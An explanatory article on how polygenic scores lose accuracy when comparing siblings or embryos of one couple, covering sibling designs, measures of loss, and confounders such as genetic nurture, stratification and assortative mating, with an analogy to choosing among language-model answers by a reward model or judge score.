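# Polygenic prediction within families and its lessons for best-of-n sampling and reward models

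## Choosing the best candidate by an imperfect score

A polygenic score is a number, computed from many places in a person's DNA, that predicts a trait such as height, years of schooling or the risk of a disease. Fertility companies use these scores to rank a couple's embryos. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, follow a similar procedure when they have a model write several answers to one question and keep the one that a second program rates highest. In both cases, the quality the chooser wants is impossible or expensive to observe when choosing, so the chooser relies on a measurable substitute.

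The target is the outcome the chooser wants, either the trait in the grown child or the true quality of the answer. The proxy is the measurable stand-in for the target. A group is the set of candidates the chooser picks one from, either the embryos of one couple or the answers to one question. Researchers usually report how well a proxy tracks its target across a whole population of many groups. But the chooser needs to know how well it tracks the target within one group, and some proxies do this much less well.

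### From association study to polygenic score

People have nearly identical DNA. The places where it differs between people are called variants. The most common kind is a single-letter difference, such as an A in some people where others have a G. People inherit two copies of almost every position, one from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of a particular version, such as the A.

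A genome-wide association study (GWAS) is a search for genetic variants associated with a trait. Researchers collect DNA from many people, most of them unrelated, and measure the trait in each. A laboratory chip reads several hundred thousand variants per person, and software infers millions more from reference genomes, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. For each variant, the researchers fit a line that relates the trait to the number of copies a person carries, adjusting for age, sex and broad ancestry. The slope of that line is the variant's estimated effect. For a disease, they compare patients with healthy people in much the same way. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* traces the method to a 2005 study and its rapid spread to a 2007 study.

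The slopes are tiny. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) puts the effect of a variant that raises height at 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy, so at most 2 millimetres for someone with two copies. Distinguishing effects this small from noise takes enormous samples. For education, *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used data from 3 million people.

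A polygenic score adds the small effects up. In the standard definition, which *A guide to computing and implementing polygenic scores in developmental research* sets out in matrix form, one person's score is

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where x is the number of copies the person carries of each variant and b is the slope from the GWAS. Suppose that a score for height used only three variants, with slopes of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 millimetres. Somebody with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 1.2. Real scores use anything from a few hundred variants to millions.

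How well the sum predicts depends on the trait. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) reports that the best scores for cognitive and educational outcomes explain up to 18% of the differences between people, a correlation of about 0.42. At that level, many people with high scores have average outcomes, and many with average scores have high ones. A variant's slope also doesn't show why the variant predicts the trait. If carriers of a variant also tend to grow up in richer homes, its slope for schooling will include part of the advantage of those homes.

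### What differs between embryos of one couple

Egg and sperm cells carry one copy of each DNA position, while other cells carry two. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, randomly determines which of the parent's two copies each one receives. A parent with one A and one G at some position passes on either with a probability of one half, independently for each child. Neighbouring positions are not independent of each other, because long stretches of DNA are inherited together. *Personality Genomics* explains that full siblings therefore share on average half of the genetic material that varies. For example, one sibling may receive a single copy of a variant where another receives two.

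Lin notes that this process is nicknamed the "Mendelian lottery". The statistician R. A. Fisher saw its value for research in 1951. *Mendelian Randomization analysis of the causal effect of adiposity on hospital costs* quotes his description of genotypes from the same mating as "beautifully randomised by the meiotic process". Genetic differences between families are not randomised in this way, and can coincide with differences in income, neighbourhood and much else.

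Take the three-variant score again, and let both parents carry one copy of each variant. Each parent scores 0.4. One child might inherit two, one and zero copies and score 1.2; another might inherit one of each and score 0.4, exactly like the parents. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, a paper on a calculator for the effects of embryo screening, write the general case as

sᵢ = c + xᵢ

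Here sᵢ is the score of embryo i, c is the average of the parents' two scores, shared by all the couple's embryos, and xᵢ is the embryo's random deviation from that average. If the parents' scores are uncorrelated, c and xᵢ each account for half of the variance in the population. The standard deviation among one couple's embryos is then √½, or about 71%, of the standard deviation among unrelated people.

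Embryo selection can work only on xᵢ. In in vitro fertilisation, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and lets the embryos grow for some days. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, the laboratory then takes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo, copies the DNA until there is enough to read, and runs it on a chip. The parents' DNA helps to fill gaps in the data. Software computes a score for each embryo and ranks them. If the clinic simply follows the ranking, it first transfers to the uterus the embryo with the highest score for a trait such as height, or the lowest score for the risk of a disease.

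Wang and colleagues retrospectively applied a breast cancer score to 1,722 embryos from 310 treatment cycles and simulated the choice. The highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a cycle differed by a median of about 25 percentiles. Many couples had little to choose from, since 45% of cycles left fewer than three embryos fit for transfer. Porneso would want at least five. A larger batch has a better chance of containing an unusually high or low score, but Porneso's stated reason, that fewer embryos are too similar for ranking to work, is not quite right, because any two siblings are equally similar on average regardless of how many others there are.

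Several American companies sell polygenic screening of embryos. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, offers to predict traits including height, body mass index and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that such screening was not ready for clinical practice. Checking the results directly would take decades, because most of the diseases screened for appear in adolescence or adulthood. Klausner and colleagues therefore estimate the benefit with a statistical model.

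### What differs between answers to one prompt

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and writes its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and, in ordinary use, draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on every run. Drawing answers this way is called sampling, and the model that produces them is called the policy. Best-of-n means sampling n answers to one prompt, scoring each and keeping the one with the highest score.

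The score often comes from a reward model. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a neural network until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. The trained network can rate answers that no person has read. The alternative is a judge, a language model with written instructions to grade an answer, say from 0 to 100, or to name the better of two. Developers also use such scores to train the policy, which is a more forceful use than picking one answer from a handful.

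In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) uses the recovery rate to measure how much a score helps. The rate is the gain from choosing by the score divided by the gain from choosing by true quality, with both gains measured relative to a random pick. It is 100% if choosing by the score does as well as choosing by true quality, 0% if it does no better than a random pick, and negative if it does worse.

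Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would pick the 0.90 answer. If a judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and has an average quality of about 0.74, so recovery is zero. The same judge may be excellent at telling prompts that get good answers from prompts that get bad ones, but that doesn't help it choose among these four answers.

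### Separating the group from the candidate

Adding ten points to every score in a group doesn't change which candidate ranks first. More generally, a factor that raises or lowers all members of a group equally has no effect on the choice among them. For embryos, these shared factors include the parents' average score, as well as the home and schools that will affect the outcome for whichever child is born. For answers to a prompt, they include the prompt's difficulty and topic. However, shared factors contribute fully to a correlation between score and outcome when it is computed across different families or prompts.

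An identity from probability theory, the law of total covariance, separates the two contributions. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means; a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a proxy and a target that come in groups,

covariance of proxy and target = covariance of group means + average covariance within groups

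To prove this, we write each candidate's proxy as its group's mean plus a deviation, do the same for the target, and multiply out. The products of two group means give the first term on the right, and the products of two deviations give the second. The mixed products sum to zero because, within each group, the mean is constant and the deviations sum to zero. If the groups differ in size, each is weighted in proportion to its size. Best-of-n selection and embryo selection depend only on the deviations.

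A toy case shows how far apart the two terms can be. There are three groups of two candidates each:

| Group | True values | Scores | Value chosen by score | Best value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7 | 8, 8.5 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 6, 4 | 5, 5.5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3, 1 | 2, 2.5 | 1 | 3 |

Score and true value are strongly correlated across all six candidates (0.88), but choosing by score gives the worse candidate every time. The chosen candidates have an average true value of 4, compared with 5 for random picks and 6 for the best picks, so recovery is −100%.

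The group means are 8, 5 and 2 for the true values and 8.25, 5.25 and 2.25 for the scores, and their covariance is 6. Within each group, the candidate whose true value is higher by 2 has a score lower by 0.5, which gives a covariance of −0.25. By the identity, the total covariance is 5.75, so nearly all of the association comes from group A being better than group B and group B better than group C. Choosing the highest score among all six candidates therefore works fairly well, since it picks the 7 in group A, the second-best candidate overall. Choosing the highest score within group A picks the same 7, which is the worse of the two candidates there.

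The overall correlation can also easily rise without any change in the choices. If the group means of both quantities were ten times as far apart and the differences within each group stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.999 and every pick would still be wrong. Conversely, a score that gives 2 to the better candidate and 1 to the worse one in every group always picks correctly, but its overall correlation is only 0.38 because it contains no information about how the groups differ.

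In terms of correlations the identity becomes a weighted sum:

overall r = √(B_S · B_T) · r_between + √(W_S · W_T) · r_within

B_S and B_T are the shares of the variance of score and target that lie between groups, and W_S and W_T are the shares that lie within them. In the toy case, r_between is 1 with a weight of 0.92, and r_within is −1 with a weight of 0.04. The perfectly inverted ranking inside the groups therefore lowers the overall correlation by 0.04. When most of the variance lies between groups, a user can infer very little about the ranking inside them from a high overall correlation and has to measure that ranking separately.

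No published score performs as badly as the one in the table, but both fields have scores that predict less well within groups. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) found that associations were 48% weaker within families than between them for IQ and 12% weaker for height, though the difference between the two traits could be chance. Landesberg's main judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall and 0.27 within prompts. For any given score, it remains to be determined how much of its accuracy holds within groups and what that means for selection, since the gain also depends on how many candidates there are and how widely they vary.

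## How much accuracy polygenic scores lose between siblings

Researchers measure the loss by comparing the slope of a trait on the score among unrelated people with the same slope within families. The first slope, the population effect β, is the difference in the trait associated with a score one standard deviation higher. The second, the direct effect δ, is the difference associated with the same increase in score when the comparison stays within a family. When score and trait are both measured in population standard deviations, β is their correlation, and its square is R², the share of the trait's variance that the score explains. If δ/β is 1, a given difference in score predicts as large a difference in the trait between siblings as between unrelated people, and if δ/β is 0.5, it predicts half as large a difference.

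### Three ways to hold the family constant

The simplest design takes pairs of siblings, subtracts one sibling's score from the other's, does the same with the trait, and fits a line to the differences:

y₁ − y₂ = δ(s₁ − s₂) + error

Here y is the trait and s the score. Whatever the siblings share, such as their parents' income or the average of their parents' scores, cancels in the subtraction. Two invented families show what this does:

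| Family | Siblings' scores | Siblings' years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 17, 16.5 |
| B | 0, −1 | 14, 13.5 |

In both families, the sibling whose score is one point higher has half a year more schooling, so δ is 0.5 years per point. A line fitted to all four people is much steeper, at 1.3 years per point, because family A has both higher scores and far more schooling.

A second design, family fixed effects, keeps every sibling as a separate observation but gives each family its own intercept:

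yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + δsᵢⱼ + error

The intercept αⱼ absorbs everything that raises or lowers the outcomes of all siblings in family j, and the slope then depends only on how siblings deviate from their family's average. With two siblings per family, each deviation is half the difference between them, so the slope is the same as in the first design. Fixed effects also work for families with three or more siblings. A close variant splits each score into the family average, s̄ⱼ, and the sibling's deviation from it, and estimates a slope for each:

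yᵢⱼ = a + δ(sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ) + β_B s̄ⱼ + error

For the invented families, β_B is 1.5, because the families' average scores differ by two points and their average schooling by three years.

The third design needs only one child per family, but it also needs DNA from both parents:

y = a + δs + γ₁s_father + γ₂s_mother + error

Controlling for the parents' scores leaves only the variation in the child's score that arises randomly in meiosis, which is also why the scores of one couple's embryos differ. Few cohorts have DNA from both parents. Okbay and colleagues had about 53,000 people with genetic data on a sibling but only about 3,500 with data on both parents, and they pooled the estimates from the two groups.

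### Why the same data give different percentages

Papers report the loss as a fall in slope, in R² or in the correlation of differences, and these measures give different figures even for the same people. For example, if a score's slope is β = 0.40 in the population and δ = 0.24 within families, the slope falls by 40% but its square falls by 64%, from 0.16 to 0.058.

The correlation of differences also depends on how alike siblings are in the trait. A correlation is a slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by that of the outcome. For pairs of strangers, the difference in score and the difference in trait both have a variance of 2, so the two standard deviations cancel and the correlation of differences is β. For siblings, the variances are 2(1 − r) and 2(1 − t), where r is the siblings' correlation in score and t their correlation in the trait. Therefore

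correlation of differences between siblings = δ · √((1 − r) / (1 − t))

If the parents' scores are uncorrelated, r is 0.5. If t is also 0.5, the square root is 1 and the correlation equals δ. In the example, the correlation is 0.20 when t is 0.3, which is 49% below β, and 0.27 when t is 0.6, which is 33% below. An unreliable test makes the loss look larger by this measure, because random errors make siblings' results less alike, which lowers t.

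The choice of baseline matters too. The population slope is a blend of the two slopes in the family-average model:

β = wδ + (1 − w)β_B

The weight w is the share of the score's variance that lies within the observed sibling groups. For pairs, w is one quarter. Embryos' deviations from their parents' average account for half the variance, but two siblings deviate less from their own mean because that mean moves with their random deviations. In the example, β_B is 0.45, so a researcher who compares δ with β_B instead of β will report a loss of 47%.

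| Measure | Comparison value | Within-family value | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, compared with β | 0.40 | 0.24 | 40% |
| Slope, compared with β_B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 47% |
| Correlation of differences (t = 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 49% |
| Squared slope | 0.16 | 0.058 | 64% |
| R² of differences (t = 0.3) | 0.16 | 0.041 | 74% |

For choosing an embryo the relevant number is δ itself, since it converts a gap in score into an expected gap in outcome.

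### Estimates for education, cognition, height and weight

*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* used data from the Twins Early Development Study, a cohort of twins born in England and Wales in the mid-1990s. Selzam's team included only fraternal twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but have the advantage of being the same age. The losses already mentioned, 48% for IQ and 12% for height, are measured against β_B, as is the 49% loss for exam grades at 16. Against the population slope, the losses are roughly 41% for IQ, 9% for height and 42% for exam grades.

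The accuracy that remained after this loss varied widely between traits. Differences in score explained 14.8% of the variance in height differences between twins, 6.4% for body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), 4.6% for exam grades and 1.5% for IQ. Selzam and colleagues also sorted the pairs by how far apart their scores were. The height gap was 8.7 centimetres larger in the tenth of pairs with the most different scores than in the tenth with the most similar scores. The IQ gap was 1.9 points larger, which could be due to chance in groups of 157 pairs.

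A much larger sample came from UK Biobank, a research database of mostly middle-aged and older British volunteers. Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, built scores from participants with no sibling in the database and tested them on those who did, about 21,000 sibling pairs for most traits. The paper's listed affiliations include Genomic Prediction, which sells genetic tests of embryos. For education, the correlation of differences was 0.256 in unrelated pairs and 0.089 in siblings, a loss of 65%. The correlation fell from 0.264 to 0.165 for a short reasoning test, from 0.345 to 0.271 for BMI and from 0.614 to 0.545 for height.

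Part of these losses comes from using correlation as the measure. The correlation for platelet count fell by 20%, from 0.490 to 0.393. By the formula above, a drop of that size would appear with no loss of slope if siblings' platelet counts correlated at about 0.22. No plausible correlation between siblings' schooling can explain the fall for education this way. Even if that correlation were zero, the slope would still have to be about half as steep within families.

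Lello and colleagues also counted how often the person with the higher score had the higher value of the trait, which is close to the task of choosing between two embryos. For education, the score ranked 59.1% of unrelated pairs correctly but only 52.8% of siblings, where a coin toss would get 50%. For height the figures were 71.8% and 68.4%. If the differences in score and trait jointly follow a normal distribution, the expected share of correct rankings is

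½ + arcsin(correlation of differences) / π

which gives 52.8% for siblings' education and 68.3% for their height, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Large differences in outcome are usually easier to call. Among siblings whose heights differed by more than 1.5 standard deviations, the score picked the taller one 89% of the time. Among siblings whose schooling differed by that much, more than seven years, it picked the one with more schooling only 55% of the time.

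Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, looked for the loss one step earlier, in the slopes of individual variants. They pooled data on 178,076 siblings from 19 studies and ran a GWAS of each of 25 traits twice, first in the ordinary way and then with the siblings' average genotype as an additional variable. If one sibling carries two copies of a variant and the other carries one, their average is 1.5, and the second analysis uses the deviations of +0.5 and −0.5. For each trait, they then combined the variants with the clearest associations into a weighted score and compared its slope in the two analyses.

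The slope shrank by 47% for education (95% confidence interval 41% to 52%), 22% for cognitive ability (6% to 37%) and 10% for height (8% to 12%). It also shrank for age at first birth (52%), depressive symptoms (50%) and smoking (19%). There was little evidence of any difference for 17 traits, including BMI and blood pressure. The loss for the same trait can also differ between cohorts. In nearly 14,000 people from a Chinese cohort, the slope for height did not shrink, and the difference from the European result was larger than chance would readily produce.

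In the same study, Howe and colleagues estimated the share of variance in education that common variants together explain. It fell from 13% in the ordinary analysis to 4% within families, a drop of about 70%, although the slopes had only halved. The share fell more because it depends on the squared slopes.

Okbay and colleagues estimated the ratio of δ to β most precisely, using siblings and parent–child trios from UK Biobank, a Scottish family study and the Swedish Twin Registry. The ratio was 0.556 for education (standard error 0.020), 0.824 for cognitive performance (0.033), 0.910 for height (0.009) and 0.962 for BMI (0.017). Squaring 0.556 gives 0.309, so 30.9% of the education score's R² is due to its direct effect. The share is 68% for cognitive performance, 83% for height and 93% for BMI. An earlier Icelandic analysis found a higher share for education, 49%.

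| Study | Measure of loss | Education | Cognitive ability | Height | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selzam and colleagues | Slope, compared with β_B | 49% (exam grades) | 48% | 12% | 15% |
| Lello and colleagues | Correlation of differences | 65% | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| Howe and colleagues | Slope, compared with β | 47% | 22% | 10% | No clear loss |
| Okbay and colleagues | Slope, compared with β | 44% | 18% | 9% | 4% |

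The studies agree closely on height, and all find a large loss of accuracy for education. Much of their disagreement about BMI disappears when the results are converted to the same measure. A slope ratio of 0.962 would produce the 21% fall in correlation if siblings' BMIs correlated at about 0.25.

The education score also loses accuracy within families when researchers use it to predict other outcomes. Across 22 outcomes related to health, cognition and social position, Okbay and colleagues found an average δ/β of 0.588, about the same as for education itself. The loss depends on the outcome as well as the score. In the twin data, the slope for an attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) score was 65% smaller within families when predicting exam grades, but not detectably smaller when predicting ADHD symptoms.

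### The dispute over cognitive ability

Estimates of how much accuracy polygenic scores for cognitive ability lose between siblings range from about one eighth to about one half. The disagreement matters in practice because couples can already buy embryo screening for intelligence.

The high estimate comes from the same British twins. In 2025, researchers who had followed them into adulthood compared the population slope with the slope within pairs at six ages between 7 and 25, using a score from a large published GWAS of intelligence. For general cognitive ability, the population slope rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.25 in adolescence and 0.30 in adulthood. The slope within pairs was 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15, or 60%, 52% and 51% of the population slope. For height and BMI in the same twins, the slope within pairs averaged 84% of the population slope, so the design does not produce a large loss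 for every trait. The estimates for cognition are imprecise. The adult slope within pairs has a standard error of 0.04, so the data are compatible with any ratio between about 25% and 80%.

A 2026 paper in the same journal reports a much smaller loss for a new score. In 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, β was 0.406 and δ was 0.355, a ratio of 0.876 with a standard error of 0.050. In 736 pairs of siblings and fraternal twins aged 9 to 10 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, an American cohort, the ratio was 0.959 with a standard error of 0.134. The American data alone are therefore consistent with both no loss and a loss of a quarter.

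The authors of the 2026 paper also corrected for the unreliability of the tests. The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who sit it twice get results that correlate at only 0.607. If the errors are random and unrelated to the genes, the correlation of a score with the underlying ability is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the test's reliability:

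0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456

This correction raises δ to 0.456 and β to 0.521. In the American cohort, which took a longer set of tests with a reliability of 0.803, δ rises from 0.363 to 0.408. There is a good case for using the corrected values to estimate how much embryo choice changes a child's ability, since parents presumably care about ability rather than the result of a five-minute test. Doing so assumes that the stable part of the result measures general ability and not just skill with words and numbers. The correction doesn't change the proportional loss, because it divides δ and β by the same number and leaves their ratio at 0.876.

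The choice of measure can't reconcile the two results either. The twin researchers standardised their variables, apparently including the differences between twins, so their ratios may behave like ratios of correlations. But standardising could turn a slope ratio of 0.876 into 0.51 only if twins were less alike in cognitive ability than strangers.

Outsiders cannot fully check the new score because its weights are a commercial secret and the authors describe its construction only in general terms. The company that owns the score paid for the research, and all the authors are employees and shareholders. According to a note by the journal's editor, all three reviewers first asked for the full algorithm. Two then accepted the authors' refusal, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper if the details were left out. The editor published it, conceding that nobody could independently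 verify how much variance the score predicts but arguing that the other findings had merit. One of the journal's associate editors advises the company, though the note says this person took no part in handling the paper.

These are good reasons to be cautious about the β of 0.406, which is well above what earlier scores achieved, but weaker reasons to doubt the ratio of 0.876. The authors also built a score from public data, starting from the same GWAS of intelligence that the twin researchers used, and report that their conclusions held for it. The ratio is also statistically indistinguishable from the 0.824 that Okbay and colleagues had found with an openly described score. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples, because both teams tested siblings from UK Biobank, probably many of the same people.

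The remaining differences are in the samples. The twins are fairly representative of young people, whereas UK Biobank consists of older volunteers who are better educated than average. The 2026 paper argues that volunteering biases δ downwards, because a sibling with a low score is more likely to take part if something else has raised their cognitive ability. Volunteering could also lower β by leaving out many poorer families, which would make δ/β higher than it is in the whole population. Until someone evaluates one openly available score in both kinds of sample with comparable cognitive tests, any δ/β from 0.5 to 0.9 is defensible for cognitive ability, though most of the sibling data support the upper half of that range.

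### Whether sibling comparisons measure the direct effect

Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, argue that sibling comparisons generally fail to recover direct genetic effects because of how the score is weighted. A variant may affect a child's schooling directly, and the same variant in the parents may affect it through the home they provide. An ordinary GWAS cannot separate the two effects, so the variant's weight is their sum. Subtracting one sibling from the other removes the parents' influence from the difference in schooling, but that influence remains in the weights, where it adds noise to the difference in score.

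In their model the slope between siblings is

(D + C) / (D + I + 2C)

where D is the variance of the direct effects, I the variance of the parental effects and C the covariance of the two. A score with purely direct weights would have a slope of 1. With D = 1, I = 0.5 and no covariance, the slope is 0.67, and the score explains only two thirds as much of the variance in sibling differences as a purely direct score would. Fletcher and colleagues confirmed the pattern by simulating traits on the real DNA of 1,813 families with two parents and two children.

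In this model, the slope can fall without the score ranking siblings any worse. If direct and parental effects are perfectly correlated across variants, with the same variances as before, the slope drops to 0.59, but the score ranks siblings exactly as a purely direct score would because its weights are a multiple of the direct ones. A low δ/β can therefore mean that the score ranks siblings badly, or only that β is inflated. R² among siblings can also mislead, because it depends on how similar the siblings' environments are. In a simulated trait without parental effects, a score that explained 25% of the variance in the population explained 14% of the variance in sibling differences if the siblings' environments were unrelated and 100% if they were identical.

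The objection holds against anyone who uses a sibling comparison to estimate how much genes matter for a trait. Okbay and colleagues likewise distinguish the direct effect of a score from the total direct effect of the variants in it. But a couple choosing an embryo has only the existing score, including any noise in its weights, so the slope between siblings is the right quantity for them. In their case, the objection mainly shows that a score with better weights could predict sibling differences more accurately.

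A different bias would arise if siblings influenced each other. Suppose each standard deviation of a sibling's score changes a person's outcome by η. The first sibling's outcome then contains δs₁ + ηs₂ and the second's contains δs₂ + ηs₁, so the difference between them is (δ − η)(s₁ − s₂). If siblings imitate each other, η is positive and the sibling design underestimates δ. Controlling for both parents' scores avoids this, because siblings' random deviations from the parental average are independent of each other. Okbay and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias in their sibling data but cite estimates that such effects are small.

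*Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* (Howe, Evans and colleagues, 2022) estimated η for education by comparing about 329,000 people who had siblings with about 50,000 only children. The education score's slope was 12% larger in people with siblings. This difference came from people with older siblings, while firstborns had about the same slope as only children. The slopes for height and BMI did not clearly differ between the groups. From how the education slope grew with each additional sibling, the team calculated that a one standard deviation rise in a sibling's score adds 0.025 years of schooling, about 11% of the 0.23 years associated with the same rise in a person's own score. The estimate is tentative because families of different sizes may differ in other ways that affect the slope. Earlier family studies had also found little evidence of a sibling effect.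 If the 11% also applied to the score of Okbay and colleagues, their δ/β for education would rise from 0.56 to at most about 0.67, so the score would still lose at least about a third of its slope between siblings.

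## Why the score predicts less well between siblings

A variant's slope in a GWAS reflects everything that differs between people with more copies of the variant and people with fewer, whether or not the variant causes the difference. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, separate the parts by adding the parents to the regression for each variant:

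y = δg + α_f g_father + α_m g_mother + error

Here g is the number of copies the child carries, the next two terms count the parents' copies, and δ is the variant's direct effect. An ordinary GWAS leaves the parents out. Since one more copy in a child goes with half a copy more in each parent on average, the child's slope then absorbs half of each parent's coefficient:

β = δ + ½(α_f + α_m) = δ + α

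This relation is exact if parents pair at random and very nearly right in typical GWAS samples.

The term α is the average slope of the child's outcome on untransmitted alleles, the copies that a parent does not pass on. These alleles cannot affect the child's own biology, but they can still predict the child's outcome. Parents' behaviour, regional and social differences, and the way people choose partners can all contribute to α. Siblings have the same parents, so α drops out when researchers compare them.

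### Parents' genes acting through the home

Suppose a variant makes people slightly more likely to stay in education. Mothers who carry it have a little more schooling on average, and perhaps better-paid jobs and more time to help with homework. Their children benefit from this whether or not they inherit the variant. But children who carry the variant are more likely to have a mother who carries it, so the GWAS slope includes some of the benefit of the home. Researchers call this an indirect genetic effect, or genetic nurture.

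Kong and colleagues looked for it in 2018 in about 22,000 Icelandic families with DNA from both parents and a child. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* describes how they computed separate education scores from the alleles each parent had passed on and those each had not. Like an adoptive parent's genes, the untransmitted alleles can shape the child's home but are not inherited by the child. According to *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes*, the untransmitted scores were 30% as strongly associated with the children's education as the children's own scores were. δ/β is therefore about 0.7, and its square is the 49% share of R² already mentioned for Iceland.

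The comparison with adoption works only if untransmitted alleles have no other link to the child's schooling. They have at least two.

### Regional and social differences that corrections miss

Population stratification means that both the frequency of a variant and the average outcome differ between parts of a population. Imagine two regions of equal size. Through accidents of past migration, at some position in the genome, 51% of copies are an A in one region and 49% in the other. The A has no effect on anyone, but the first region has better schools and its people average one more year of education. In a GWAS of both regions together, each A would be associated with 0.02 more years of education, or about one week.

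Among the 3,952 variants most clearly associated with education in the GWAS by Okbay and colleagues, the median slope is 1.4 weeks per copy. A difference of two percentage points in frequency can therefore produce a false slope of one week, nearly as large as the ones researchers are looking for. This false slope disappears in comparisons between siblings who grew up in the same region, but it remains for untransmitted alleles. A parent's untransmitted A also indicates where the family lives, so stratification can be mistaken for genetic nurture.

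The standard correction adds principal components to the GWAS as control variables. These are the directions along which the genomes in a sample differ most, and they tend to follow broad ancestry. Young (2024), in *Genome-wide association studies have problems due to confounding*, warns that this correction often removes only part of the problem. Tan and colleagues used it and still found a lot of bias, possibly because components computed from common variants capture recent population structure poorly. Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert (2026), in *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, point out that Lello and colleagues built their scores without principal components, which may have contributed to the unusually large loss they found for education.

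### Partners who resemble each other

People with a lot of schooling tend to have children with each other. This assortative mating creates correlations between genetic variants that aren't physically linked. A child who inherits from the father a variant that raises schooling is more likely than chance would predict to inherit other such variants from the mother. Over generations, these variants also come to lie together on the same chromosomes. The GWAS estimate for each variant then includes part of the effect of the others. Most of this excess disappears between siblings, because parents pass on different chromosomes independently.

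Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, calculate that assortative mating on a trait eventually inflates the slopes by an average factor of about

1 / (1 − h²ρ)

where h² is the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that is due to genes, and ρ is the correlation between partners in the trait. For height, with h² of about 0.8 and ρ of about 0.25, the factor is 1.25.

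Assortative mating makes a whole score lose less of its slope between siblings than a single variant does, because the score already counts many of the genes that each variant is linked to. Only the genes it does not measure can add to its slope in the population. A complete score would therefore lose nothing, and a weak score would lose the most. Tan and colleagues used this to test whether assortative mating alone could explain the loss for education. Their score built from ordinary GWAS slopes explained 5.3% of the variance, and their score built from direct effects explained 1.8%. The weaker score should have lost more of its slope within families, but it lost much less, so assortative mating cannot be the only cause.

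Partners also resemble each other genetically more than their schooling can explain. Okbay and colleagues calculate that if couples matched only on years of education, the correlation between their polygenic scores for education would be 0.031. In British couples it was 0.175. For height, the expected and observed values were much closer, at 0.087 and 0.106. In *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment*, Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik (2025) studied 1.5 million Norwegians and concluded that partners match less on education itself than on factors associated with it, especially social background.

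### Inflated weights and noisy weights

These causes distort the weights in different ways, and only some distortions affect the choice of an embryo. Tan and colleagues write the population effect of a variant as

β = aδ + s

where a is the same for all variants and s is an error that differs from variant to variant and is unrelated to δ. If every s is zero, each weight is simply a times what it should be, and embryos keep their order. If the errors vary, the order can change even when they average out to zero. Take three variants with direct effects of 3, 2 and 1 weeks of schooling. Embryo P carries one, one and zero copies, and embryo Q carries zero, one and two.

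| Weights used | Score of P | Score of Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects: 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 4 | P |
| All inflated by half: 4.5, 3, 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 | P |
| With errors of −1, 0 and +1: 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 6 | Q |

Assortative mating on the trait itself mainly produces inflation, since variants with larger direct effects also get more credit for effects that are not their own. Stratification produces noise, because whether a variant is common in a prosperous region is unrelated to its effect on learning. Parental effects can produce either inflation or noise. In the model by Fletcher and colleagues, the result depends on how closely parental effects track the direct effects.

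Tan and colleagues combined data on 34 traits from 17 cohorts, 16 of European ancestry and one Chinese. They estimated the correlation between direct and population effects across the genome, correcting for sampling error. If population effects were only inflated direct effects, this correlation would be 1. Of the 30 traits with enough European data, 27 had a correlation below 1, and the other three gave no usable estimate. For education the correlation was 0.689, so even an enormous GWAS of population effects would produce a score that captured only about half of the variance that direct effects create between siblings.

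The part of population effects unrelated to direct effects made up 48.3% of their variance for education, 58.7% for depressive symptoms, 10.7% for height and 10.2% for BMI. Inflation was less of a problem. The estimate of *a* for education was 1.131 (standard error 0.072), so it may not differ from 1. For cognitive performance, *a* was below 1. Howe and colleagues had reported that population effects were too large for both traits, but they examined only the variants with the strongest associations, which Tan and colleagues suggest may explain part of the difference.

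The two distortions together determine how far a score's slope falls. If the variants are independent and the GWAS is large enough to make sampling error negligible, the model implies

δ/β of the score = (1 − share of variance unrelated to direct effects) / a

For education this gives 0.517 / 1.131, or 0.46, and almost all of the reduction comes from noise. For BMI it gives about 0.90 if a is 1. Okbay and colleagues measured somewhat higher ratios, 0.556 for education and 0.962 for BMI. One likely reason is that the variants with the strongest associations dominate a real score. Tan and colleagues expect these variants to contain relatively less noise than the rest of the genome, where most variants have little or no direct effect.

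### How far the causes can be told apart

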